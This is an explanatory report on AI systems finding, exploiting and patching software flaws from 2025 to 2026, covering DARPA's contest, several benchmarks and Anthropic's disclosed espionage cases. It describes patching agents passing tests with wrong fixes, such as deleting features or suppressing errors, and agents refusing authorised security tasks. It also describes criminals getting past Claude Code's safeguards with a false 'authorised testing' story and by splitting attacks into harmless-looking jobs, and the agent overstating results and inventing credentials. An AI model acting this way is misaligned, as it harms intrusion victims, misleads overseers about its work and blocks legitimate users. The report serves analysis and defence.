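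To measure what the newer methods added, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary parallel fuzzing on all 63 planted flaws three times, for up to six hours per fuzz target. The fuzzing found 34 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java inputs often have to follow complicated formats, and many of the Java flaws made a program run too long rather than clearly crash. The contest systems found 54 of the planted flaws. Fuzzing missed 22 of these, 15 of them in tasks that came with a code change, so about 32 were within reach of a method that uses no language model. Zhang and colleagues credit the language models with most of the improvement, since three of the systems had little else beyond ordinary fuzzing.

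The finders also had models write inputs to prove one suspected flaw at a time. Advice written by people made a large difference. In Team Atlanta's test on 11 kinds of Java flaw, the model it chose for the contest final succeeded in 36 of 110 attempts with an early version of the advice and in 95 with the final version.

Conventional software decided whether an input worked, regardless of who or what wrote it. The build included *sanitizers*, extra checks that stop a program when it does something forbidden, such as writing outside its own memory. Atlantis ran each input again in a copy of the organisers' setup. If the task came with a code change, it also checked that the input did not crash the older version. Then it compared the chains of function calls that led to the crashes and discarded duplicates. In the surviving logs, 118 of 1,003 candidate proofs passed verification. Atlantis received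 credit for 43 flaws in the official results.

A system could also be too strict when checking proofs. One planted flaw in systemd, a part of most Linux systems, crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each input up to 100 times, but competing systems that ran it only once discarded valid proofs.

### Writing and testing the patch

Atlantis gave each proved flaw to eight agents with different designs, six built by the team and two adapted from public coding tools. Kim and colleagues had found that no agent was best on every flaw and that each failed on some programs, so Atlantis ran them in parallel and needed only one to succeed. Buttercup used four agents in sequence to diagnose the cause, choose a repair strategy, write the code and, if the patch failed, work out why and advise on the next attempt.

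Both systems tested patches in much the same way. The patched program had to compile, no longer crash on the original input, and pass the project's own tests. Before submitting, Atlantis also tried the patch against the other crashing inputs it had collected, because a patch may block one route to a flaw and leave another open. Buttercup did this throughout, with up to 15 inputs for each sanitizer. Atlantis had a model judge whether the patch fixed the underlying cause, and it rejected any patch that altered the fuzz target instead of the program. Testing one patch for the web server Nginx could take more than ten minutes, which limited how many agents Team Atlanta could usefully run.

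Kim and colleagues call a patch that passes such tests *plausible* rather than correct. An agent can make a crash disappear by deleting the feature that contains the flaw. In Java, it can also wrap the program in code that catches and ignores every error, so the test no longer detects the flaw even though it remains. The organisers therefore tested each patch against proofs from all the teams, not just the team that wrote the patch, and had people review the submitted patches after the contest.

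### What the teams found and repaired

DARPA first said the final had 70 planted flaws, then corrected the number to 63, which raised the share found from 77% to 86% and the share patched from 61% to 68%. The table uses the corrected figures from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and a later count of the real flaws by Zhang and colleagues.

| | Planted flaws | Real flaws, DARPA's count | Real flaws, later count |
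|---|---|---|---|
| In the programs | 63 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Found | 54 | 18 | 25 |
| Patched | 43 | 11 | 12 |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 80% | 61% | 48% |

DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws "identified", but the 43 patched flaws are 68% of all 63 and 80% of the 54 that the teams found. Of the 18 real flaws DARPA reported, six were in C programs and 12 in Java programs, but DARPA does not break down the 11 patches by language. Because there were so few real flaws, their lower patching rate could be partly chance, but it fell further in the later count. The success rate for finding real flaws cannot be calculated, because nobody knows how many others the programs contained.

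Like the semifinal figures, these totals combine results from multiple systems, in this case seven. Atlantis alone proved 43 flaws and submitted about 31 correct patches. Trail of Bits (2025) reports 28 flaws and 19 patches for Buttercup. Finding and patching had both improved since the semifinal, when the teams together found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Better systems surely explain some of the improvement, but the organisers had also raised the budgets and dropped a rule that teams had to prove a flaw before earning points for patching it.

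The systems analysed 54 million lines of code and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. The maker of the hospital's image server needed weeks. Most of that time would have gone to confirming the report, reviewing the fix and preparing a release, steps the contest didn't include.

DARPA's best-known figure, $152, is the average cost per "competition task", a term its announcement does not define, and is certainly not the cost of repairing a flaw. Trail of Bits spent $39,600 on computing and models during the final, or about $2,100 for each of its 19 patches. The same calculation for Atlantis gives about $3,300 per patch. These figures include searches that found nothing, but not the two years of development. They still compare well with the cost of an expert's time and with the larger rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw.

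The final ranking is a weaker measure of skill than it seems. Atlantis scored 392.8 points and Buttercup 219.4, but Buttercup's score hardly rose after the third of the seven phases. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause was the Wireshark task, whose compiled files took up about a terabyte and could fill a system's disks. They think a system that reliably applied standard methods would have finished in the top three. Atlantis narrowly avoided a problem too. Hours before the deadline, Team Atlanta noticed that it would not patch any file with "fuzz" in its path. The rule was meant to protect the fuzz targets, but the organisers had been putting "ossfuzz" in front of the projects' names.

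### What the contest made easier

Planted flaws are easier to score than real ones, and may be easier to find. Around half of the 63 could be found with a single standard method. A few were obvious backdoors marked with the word "flag", and the correct repair was to delete them. When a task came with a code change, the system knew roughly where to look. Developers have the same information when they check new code, so success on these tasks is evidence that the systems could help catch flaws before a release, but weaker evidence that they could find flaws that have been in old code for years.

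The prepared fuzz targets probably helped more, since someone had already chosen which functions to test. The organisers included five more projects without fuzz targets but did not score them. The final therefore shows little about how such systems perform on unprepared programs. It also covered only C and Java, and only flaws that the automated checks could detect, which excludes most missing permission checks.

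Patching also suffered when the crash gave little information. Every contest system failed to patch the same seven planted Java flaws, as did both coding agents that Zhang and colleagues tried afterwards. Four of the flaws were infinite loops, which do not point to the faulty line as a memory error does. The patching agents had relied heavily on that clue.

### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

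The contest's patch figures are more reliable than those from an ordinary benchmark because people checked the patches. Zhang and colleagues measured how much that checking mattered. They tested MultiRetrieval, one of the patching agents inside Atlantis, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. Neither was a complete contest system. Each agent received the crashing input and the error report for every planted flaw, and had three runs with up to three patches in each. Two experts then read the patches that had passed all the automatic tests.

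| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed every test | Correct on review | Wrong on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 31 | 26 (46%) |
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 | 20 (38%) |

With tests alone, Claude Code would have appeared to repair 84% of the planted flaws. It really repaired 52%.

Some of the wrong patches stopped the symptom without fixing its cause. For an infinite loop, an agent would cap the number of repetitions instead of correcting the condition that should have ended the loop. Others closed only one path to the flaw, or created a new problem, such as memory that the program never released. The most troubling patches changed what the program did. In libavif, an image library, one patch stopped the crash but produced wrong colours along the edges, because the colour conversion depends on neighbouring pixels. The tests did not cover that case. In the invented hospital,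 a patch like this would block the attacker but alter the scans without warning.

The best contest systems did better, with 84% of Atlantis's patches and 79% of Buttercup's judged correct. All 11 patches from Shellphish, a university team, were correct. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, which may have helped, but it also submitted few patches. Theori and the Fuzzing Brain team each submitted about 60, of which 32% and 23%, respectively, were correct. These rates are not directly comparable with those of the two agents, because contest systems could withhold doubtful patches. More testing evidently helps, but about one in five or six patches from the top two systems was still wrong.

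The agents date from 2025, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but someone would still need to review their patches. A test can show that a particular crash no longer happens, but only a person who knows what the program is for can tell whether it still works as intended. For most open-source software, that person is a maintainer. Maintainers did not judge the patches for planted flaws, and there was nobody to install those patches because the flaws existed only in the contest's copies of the software.

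### The systems after the contest

DARPA required the finalists to publish their code. Four did so on the day of the results, and the others did so later. DARPA and its partner agency for health research added $1.4 million to help the teams bring the technology into software that critical services depend on. Trail of Bits released a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop, and Team Atlanta gave half of its $4 million prize to a Georgia Tech laboratory, partly to keep Atlantis running on open-source projects.

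More than half a year after the code was published, Chin and colleagues, most of them at Georgia Tech, described all seven systems as largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. The teams had written them for the contest's cloud service, which the organisers had since shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage. Four of the seven teams had published a local version or instructions for one, but nobody could combine the best fuzzer from one system with the best patcher from another. A slide title in the outline of OpenSSF's talk *OSS-CRS* (2026) describes the open-sourced systems as "largely unmaintained".

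Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS, a common framework for running such systems on a single machine. They moved the three flaw-finding parts of Atlantis into it, and each part took between one and about four days of one person's work. They then ran the combined system on eight real projects, for up to 24 hours and with $50 of language-model use per project. It found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them serious. A language model drafted patches, the framework tested them, and the researchers read every one before sending it to the maintainers. When the paper appeared in March 2026, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed a fourth and not yet replied to the other six reports. The paper does not say whether the three fixes used the machine-written patches.

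The waiting reports are an early, small example of the backlog that grew later in 2026. They also show how different the outcomes were for finding flaws and patching them. In the contest, a patch took 45 minutes and didn't need a maintainer's approval.

*What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a February podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), reports that contest teams' systems had since found other bugs in the Linux kernel and in CUPS, the printing software used on many computers. OpenSSF, an industry body within the Linux Foundation, has become the main home for what survives of the contest. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, announced on 2 April that it was taking in OSS-CRS. It also hosts FuzzingBrain, the fourth-placed system, and has accepted a third tool. OSS-CRS entered as a "sandbox" project, which according to Georgia Tech (2026) brings mentoring, regular meetings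 and publicity. It was still looking for users and was far from the routine use that ordinary fuzzing already had.

Chin and colleagues reused Atlantis's flaw-finders almost unchanged but replaced its eight patching agents with a simpler one they wrote. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others could adapt the published systems to write exploits. Anyone who did so would need only the parts that find flaws and would not have to wait for a maintainer to reply.

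## 2025 outside the contest: bug-finding agents in use and the first AI-run intrusions

When DARPA held its contest final in August 2025, Google and OpenAI were already running bug-finding agents on software in everyday use, and a criminal had used a commercial coding agent to steal data from healthcare providers and government bodies. Both uses relied on general language models, so the same model could in principle be used for either. In May 2025, the Stanford University group that built Cybench had measured how good such models were at each job.

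### The same flaws to find, exploit and patch

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 vulnerabilities from 25 open-source systems. In each case, an organisation had confirmed the flaw and paid the outsider who reported it a reward, known as a *bug bounty*, of between $10 and $30,485.

The group turned each flaw into three tasks. For detection, the agent got the source code, a running copy of the software and any logins it needed, and had to find a flaw and write an exploit with no hint about where to look. For the exploit task, it also got the full bug report and had to cause a specific kind of damage. For the patch task, it got the details of the flaw and had to change the code so that the researchers' exploit failed and the software still passed its tests.

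One of the systems was Lunary, a platform for AI developers. Its code let a logged-in user delete another customer's project because it never checked who owned the project. The AI Cyber Challenge mostly left out missing permission checks like this one. To score such cases, the researchers ran the agent's exploit on the flawed version and on repaired versions. If it worked on the flawed version and failed on a repaired one, the agent had found the flaw repaired in that version. The method works for any type of vulnerability, but an agent might get no credit for finding a flaw missing from the researchers' collection.

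They tested eight agents, with up to three attempts per task. Three were AI companies' own coding agents: Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with two models. The other five ran in a simple loop with access to a command line.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| Codex with o4-mini | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Simple agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |
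| Simple agent with GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55% | 50% |
| Simple agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40% | 45% |
| Simple agent with o3 | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| Simple agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50% |

The best success rates were 12.5% for detection, 67.5% for exploitation and 90% for patching. The averages across all eight agents were about 4%, 47% and 63%. Patching seems to have matured first, then exploitation, with detection far behind.

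The measured gap between patching and exploiting is uncertain and depends partly on the agent. With the same o3 model, Codex patched 90% of the flaws and the simple agent patched 35%, and three of the five simple agents were better at exploiting than at patching. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the coding agents' tools for reading and editing files helped with patches but did little for exploits. Codex also refused to work on safety grounds in 11% to 14% of cases, which may have lowered its exploit scores. A patch counted as a success if it passed tests written by people, which the group acknowledges could miss a broken feature or an incomplete fix. Experts later rejected many patches for the contest's planted flaws that had passed every test, so Codex's true patch rate is probably no higher than 90%.

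The gap between detection and the other two is much larger, which fits the steep drop in GPT-4's performance in 2024 when it had no description of the flaw. In one intermediate test, the group told the agents only the general category of the flaw, and the total value of the bounties they detected rose from $9,700 to $18,705. There are fewer than 1,000 such categories, so someone with enough money could try each one.

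Detection may have led in practice despite being the weakest skill in a benchmark because a company hunting for flaws can run its agent over hundreds of programs and publish only the hits, while a patching agent has to fix the specific flaw it is given. The figures are still not very reassuring for defenders, since every model that could repair a fair share of reported flaws could also exploit a fair share of them.

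### Big Sleep and a flaw that attackers already knew

In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another vulnerability in SQLite. Joyce (2025), who runs Google's threat intelligence work, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that only attackers had known of this one and that they were about to exploit it. Joyce believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to directly stop an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

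Google's analysts knew that attackers planned to exploit a flaw in SQLite, which gave the agent, Big Sleep, a reason to look there. Big Sleep's part, as far as Joyce describes it, was to locate the flaw. Otherwise, a person would have had to compare two versions of the source code by eye while the attackers prepared, and might have found the flaw too late. Google then reported the flaw for patching.

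If the account is right, this is the most direct benefit to defenders from any AI system in 2025, because the attackers lost a zero-day they already had. The 2024 flaw, by contrast, had never reached an official release. But Joyce gives no details of the attackers or their targets, so outsiders have to take Google's word that an attack was imminent. SQLite also runs inside many other programs, whose makers had to adopt the new version before their users were protected.

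### CodeMender and Aardvark

Google's next agent, CodeMender, repairs security flaws. Popa and Flynn (2025) announced in *Introducing CodeMender* on 6 October that open-source projects had accepted 72 of its security fixes over the previous six months, some in projects as large as 4.5 million lines of code. This is better evidence than a contest score because the maintainers of real programs accepted the changes. It puts machine-written patches at the second of the four stages of maturity, success on real software, sometime between April and October 2025. Popa and Flynn do not say how many fixes Google submitted, so readers cannot calculate how often maintainers rejected them.

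CodeMender runs on Google's Gemini models and uses a debugger, fuzzers, solvers and a source code browser. It looks for the cause of a flaw, writes a change and tests it. A second model then compares the old and new code to look for anything the change might have broken. If it finds a problem, the agent tries again. In one case, the crash report pointed to a write outside the proper memory area, but the mistake was in how the program tracked nested elements as it read an XML file. The agent traced the crash to that mistake and fixed it in a few lines. An agent that relied on the crash report alone might well have suppressed the symptom without fixing the cause, as agents did with many of the contest's infinite loops.

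The agent can also rewrite code before anyone finds a flaw in it. Google had it annotate parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, so that the compiler inserts checks on the size of each memory area. In 2023 an attacker had used a flaw in libwebp to break into iPhones without the owner tapping anything. Popa and Flynn claim that the annotations would have made that flaw, and most others of its type in the annotated code, impossible to exploit. The same checks in the hospital's image server would have made the false image size harmless, even if nobody had noticed the missing check. Popa and Flynn do not say how many of the 72 fixes were preventive and how many repaired a known vulnerability.

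Google's researchers still read every patch before sending it to the project's maintainers, who decided whether to accept it. Google did not announce until 29 July 2026 that it was connecting CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service (Kilian and Ingram, 2026).

OpenAI launched Aardvark, its own agent for finding and fixing flaws, the same October. Underhill (2025), in *Aardvark*, thought it might be a pivotal shift, but OpenAI published less evidence for it than Google had for CodeMender. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the agent first reads a whole project and writes down what the project needs to protect. It then checks each new change to the code against that description and tries to trigger any suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the software. If that works, Codex drafts a patch, Aardvark scans it, and an engineer reviews it and can apply it with one click. Aardvark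 does not use fuzzing, and OpenAI says the agent can also find logic errors, which fuzzers tend to miss.

Aardvark found 92% of the known and planted flaws in OpenAI's test projects. That is far above BountyBench's 12.5%, but OpenAI used a newer model, chose the projects itself and does not report how many false alarms Aardvark raised. Flaws it found in open-source software had received ten CVE numbers. OpenAI does not say how many fixes were accepted.

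By then Aardvark had been running for several months on OpenAI's own code and that of some partners, so a few companies were already using such an agent in their ordinary work. Others had to apply for a private test. In March 2026 OpenAI renamed the agent Codex Security and opened it to business customers as a research preview. OpenAI had also loosened its disclosure policy, dropping rigid deadlines because they can pressure developers and because it expected such tools to find more and more bugs. That is considerate towards maintainers, but a flaw can stay unfixed longer without a deadline.

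### An AI tester on a university network

Intrusion skills also have legitimate uses, such as penetration testing. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*) compared ten professional testers with AI agents on a large university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The university had given permission. The researchers gave each professional an ordinary student account and asked them to work for at least ten hours. They then gave the same task to several existing agents and to their own agent, ARTEMIS.

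In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a task list and assigns work to other agents, up to eight at once in the trial. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before the system submits it. To keep going for hours, the system summarises its progress, clears the model's working memory and resumes from the summary. The researchers ran it for 16 hours and counted only the first ten hours.

The score for each finding combined its severity with how difficult it was to detect and exploit. One professional came first with 111.4 points. The better of two ARTEMIS versions came second with 95.2, ahead of the other nine people. It submitted 11 findings, nine of them valid. The scoring rewarded technical difficulty more than client reports usually do, so the ranking depends partly on the formula. The agent would have come second on severity alone and third by number of valid findings.

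The other version, which ran entirely on OpenAI's GPT-5, came seventh of the 15 entrants that submitted anything, and only 55% of its findings were valid. The same model in Cybench's plain agent came last. On the Cybench puzzles, however, GPT-5 had solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with the plain agent, and Lin and colleagues attributed the difference to chance. So the puzzles had not measured the ability to keep track of a long job, which mattered on a large network. Puzzle scores had also risen, from 17.5% for the best model in August 2024 to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

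Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, while the researchers assume a professional charges $60 an hour. They paid their own testers more than that, a flat $2,000 each. The agent was worse than the human testers at tasks that required clicking through a graphical interface, and it raised more false alarms.

This was a real network with real users, which no agent in the 2024 experiments had faced at this scale. The task was still easier than a criminal's. The agent had access from the start through the student account, and it earned no points for staying unnoticed. A researcher watched throughout and could stop the agent, while the university's IT staff monitored the network for trouble.

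Claude Code was also in the trial but found nothing because it refused the task. ARTEMIS ran on some of the same models and never refused. Lin and colleagues conclude that the difference came from the surrounding program and its instructions, and criminals had discovered much the same thing months earlier.

### GTG-2002: one criminal and a coding agent

The first intrusion that Anthropic disclosed appears in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). A criminal whom the company labels GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data from what Anthropic believes were at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of locking the victims' files as ransomware gangs usually do, and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, sometimes more.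 Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid.

The person gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, with preferred methods of attack and a cover story that the work was authorised security testing. Under these instructions, Claude Code searched for vulnerable systems, collected passwords, moved through the networks and chose which data to copy. It also read the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and wrote the ransom notes.

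Anthropic has described the agent's autonomy in different ways. In August it wrote that Claude had made tactical and strategic decisions, and Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, when the company had a more striking case to compare it with, it wrote that people had been very much in the loop. These descriptions are compatible if a person directed the operation while the agent carried it out, which would put the case in the middle of the scale of autonomy.

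On 17 July, in the piece announcing the SQLite find, Joyce wrote that Google had not yet seen anything like an agentic attack. Anthropic later said it had discovered GTG-2002 in June. A company that sells a model can watch how customers use it, while a network defender may see only the commands that arrive.

CodeMender's first accepted patches and GTG-2002's break-ins both date from around the middle of 2025, and the published dates are too imprecise to show which came first. AI systems therefore reached the second stage of maturity in writing patches and in carrying out intrusions, at least with a person in charge, at about the same time. They had reached it in finding flaws the year before.

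### GTG-1002: spies who approved the important steps

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-backed group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, reports roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins, so most of the attempts seem to have failed.

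The operators built a framework around Claude Code that split each attack into small technical jobs that each looked harmless on its own. They told the model they worked for a security firm and that it was helping with a defensive test. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

| Part of the intrusion | Work by Claude | Decision by a person |
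|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Very little | Named the organisation |
| Scouting | Mapped its systems and services | None reported |
| Getting in | Found a flaw and prepared an exploit | Approved the exploit's use |
| Spreading | Collected passwords and tested where they worked | Authorised use of the passwords and access to the most sensitive systems |
| Stealing data | Searched, copied and sorted the data | Approved what to take |
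| Keeping records | Wrote up each phase | None reported |

In one example, the AI spent one to four hours finding a flaw and getting in, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In another, the AI spent two to six hours stealing a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes on review. The operators' control was rather light, but the AI was still a supervised agent because they chose the victims and could stop any attack before the exploit or the theft.

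The agent was also unreliable. It overstated its results, claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented public information as secret discoveries. The operators had to check its claims, and Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Trying a password quickly shows whether it works, but each failed login gives the victim a chance to notice the intrusion.

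### The dispute over how autonomous it was

Outside researchers soon questioned the report. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* describes their doubts that coding agents had made a new level of automated attack possible. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that specialists suspected the company of understating the human role, and that some saw the whole disclosure as marketing.

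Everything known about the operation comes from Anthropic, which sells the model the intruders used. Its 13-page report names no victim and lists no network addresses, file fingerprints or other traces that would let a defender look for the same intruders and confirm the story. Anthropic also admitted that a cover story had got past its safeguards and that its model made things up, which weighs against the charge that the report was marketing. The company might still benefit from publicity suggesting that spies prefer its model.

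The group also used familiar tools, overwhelmingly open-source programs that penetration testers use every day, such as network scanners and password crackers. Anthropic wrote in its report that the novelty lay in having a model operate the tools together, and that other groups could copy the approach more easily because it needed no special malware. Critics could fairly question how new this was, but Anthropic's argument is stronger on which technology matured first, because an agent can carry out an intrusion without new tools. The familiar tools were good news for the victims because defences against them already existed.

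The figure of 80% to 90% is harder to defend. Anthropic derived it from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, and in the full report it refers to tactical work. In Anthropic's shorter announcement, it is a share of the whole campaign, which includes the human decisions about whom to attack and what to steal. The announcement also originally gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

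That mistake matters because speed is the main evidence that no person was directing each step. Even the corrected rate is too fast for someone typing, but it doesn't show that the model was choosing the steps, since an ordinary script can also send several requests a second. In one passage of the report, the operators' framework tracks the attack and moves it from one phase to the next, while in others Claude splits up the attack and picks targets inside the network. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from the report how much of the planning came from the model and how much from the framework.

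Even if the criticism is right, an agent carried out most of the hands-on work in a few real break-ins, with people approving the dangerous steps. Intrusions with little or no human direction first appeared in 2026.

### What investigators saw across the year

In March 2026, the Google-owned incident response firm Mandiant published its *M-Trends 2026 Report*, which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations. The firm does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", because the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures.

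Mandiant did find attackers using AI to write more convincing messages. To avoid detection, some of their malicious programs queried a language model while running. One program used an AI tool already installed on the victim's machine to search for login tokens. These uses fall at the low end of the scale, where AI is an aid. *Nowhere, man* (2026), from the security firm Sophos, similarly concludes that, apart from better phishing and similar scams, the change many people had predicted for 2025 "just didn't happen".

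Neither verdict contradicts Anthropic's account. A handful of AI-run break-ins would hardly show in a year's worth of cases, and an investigator who finds that an intruder used a stolen password will record that, whether a person or an AI entered it. Mandiant was judging why breaches succeed, not who carries them out. Its verdict is good evidence that AI-run intrusions had no visible effect on overall security in 2025, but much weaker evidence that they were rare. Anthropic later counted 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but that figure covers every kind of cyber misuse, of which running an intrusion from end to end is only the most extreme.

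Attackers got faster in 2025, mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI. According to Mandiant, the median time for one criminal group to break in and pass the access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant attributes this to groups now working together directly and installing each other's tools in advance. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates the average time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that attacks typically began before a patch existed. Mandiant's figure for flaws disclosed in 2023 was plus five days.

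In Mandiant's cases, exploits were the most common way in, as they had been for six years, but they accounted for only 32% of the intrusions. Phone calls that tricked staff accounted for 11%, and access left over from an earlier break-in for 10%. Even if CodeMender and its rivals had patched every flaw in 2025 and every organisation had installed the patches at once, about two thirds of the intruders would still have got in.

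## Spring 2026: one model that finds flaws, writes exploits and completes simulated attacks

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it withheld from general release. The best results of 2025 had come from separate systems, each using a model for one job: Big Sleep found flaws, CodeMender repaired them and ARTEMIS worked through a live network. Mythos Preview could find flaws, write exploits and take over a simulated company network, in some tests with very little supporting software.

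### Whether Anthropic trained it for this

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model in these skills and that they came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, makes the stronger claim that Anthropic didn't train the model on security tasks. The claims differ because a company could include some security problems in a model's programming exercises without making attack skill a goal. Outsiders can't check either claim because the training material is not public.

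The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly thinks attack skill is increasingly a by-product of progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within weeks, which supports this explanation. If this explanation is right, a company that makes a model better at programming also makes it better at carrying out intrusions, and can only decide who may use the model and for what.

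### 271 flaws in Firefox

The clearest result in finding flaws came from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Mozilla first worked with Anthropic to scan Firefox with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Firefox 148 fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs from that work. Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150, released in the week of 20 April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities from this first trial. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) calls this "an extraordinary number". TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as writing that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

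The second count is about twelve times the first, but that doesn't mean Mythos Preview is twelve times better at finding flaws, because the second search may have covered more code or used more computing time. Opus 4.6 had already searched some of the same program, though, so the easiest flaws should have been gone. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mozilla rated the new model as highly as elite human researchers but said it had found no entirely new classes of vulnerability. The new model probably changed how many flaws someone could find in a few weeks more than it changed what kinds they could find.

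### From a crash to a working exploit

An attacker who can crash the hospital's image server with a false image size still has most of the hard work to do. To take over the server, the attacker has to control what the program overwrites in memory, use that to read and change other parts of memory, and then make the program run the attacker's own instructions. Modern software makes this harder, for example by placing its code at random locations in memory.

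*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far models get along this path. (Brumley co-founded the company that built Mayhem.) The test used 41 known, patched flaws in V8, the part of Chrome and several other browsers that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. The agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no input that triggered the flaw. It had 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one action, and three attempts at each flaw. V8's usual defences were on, including a *sandbox* meant to confine the damage to one area of memory.

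Lee and Brumley divided the path into 16 abilities and had conventional software check each one. If an agent claimed that it could read any part of memory, the software placed a random number in memory and checked whether the exploit could fetch it. It then repeated the test with a different memory layout, so an exploit that relied on a memorised address would fail. The table gives the number of flaws on which a model reached each stage in at least one of its three attempts.

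| Stage reached, out of 41 flaws | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 23 |
| Gained some control of memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| Got past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choice | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of an attempt | $204 | $51 | $30 | $28 |

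Every model could use a patch to locate the faulty code. The models differed most at the sandbox, which only Mythos Preview regularly got past. GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one flaw when Lee and Brumley used it inside Codex instead of their plain setup. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Mythos Preview's score as 21. That score includes a second round of tests in which the software prompted the model along the way, so 18 is the fairer figure for comparison with the other models.

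Three attempts at all 41 flaws cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw that Mythos Preview fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits such an exploit for one of these flaws. In one case the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Reliability matters to a real attacker, who may get only one attempt before the victim notices. Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had once discussed the plan that Mythos Preview used, but dismissed it as too complex.

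Each task began with the patch, so the test directly measures the n-day problem. Someone with this model could take a newly released patch and, for a good share of such flaws, have an attack ready to use against people who had not installed it. However, the test used V8 alone, not a whole browser. Cheng and colleagues compare full success to taking control of one browser tab, which is serious but does not give control of the computer.

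### The same skill on 898 flaws

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of software: 520 flaws from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The agent got a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, but not the patch. It had one attempt and two hours. To succeed, it had to retrieve a piece of text that it could read only by running code with privileges it was not supposed to have. A second model then checked whether the agent had used the assigned flaw.

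In the main test the researchers turned the standard defences off. They then repeated the successful cases with the defences on.

| Model | Exploited, defences off | Still exploited, defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |

Mythos Preview had the best score, 157 out of 898, or 17%. The researchers told Epoch AI that perhaps only 60% to 70% of the flaws can lead to a takeover, which would raise its share to about 27%. The defences that ordinary computers already have stopped more than two thirds of its exploits. For someone running the software, that is the most useful number in the study, although 45 working exploits from a single attempt at each flaw is still a lot.

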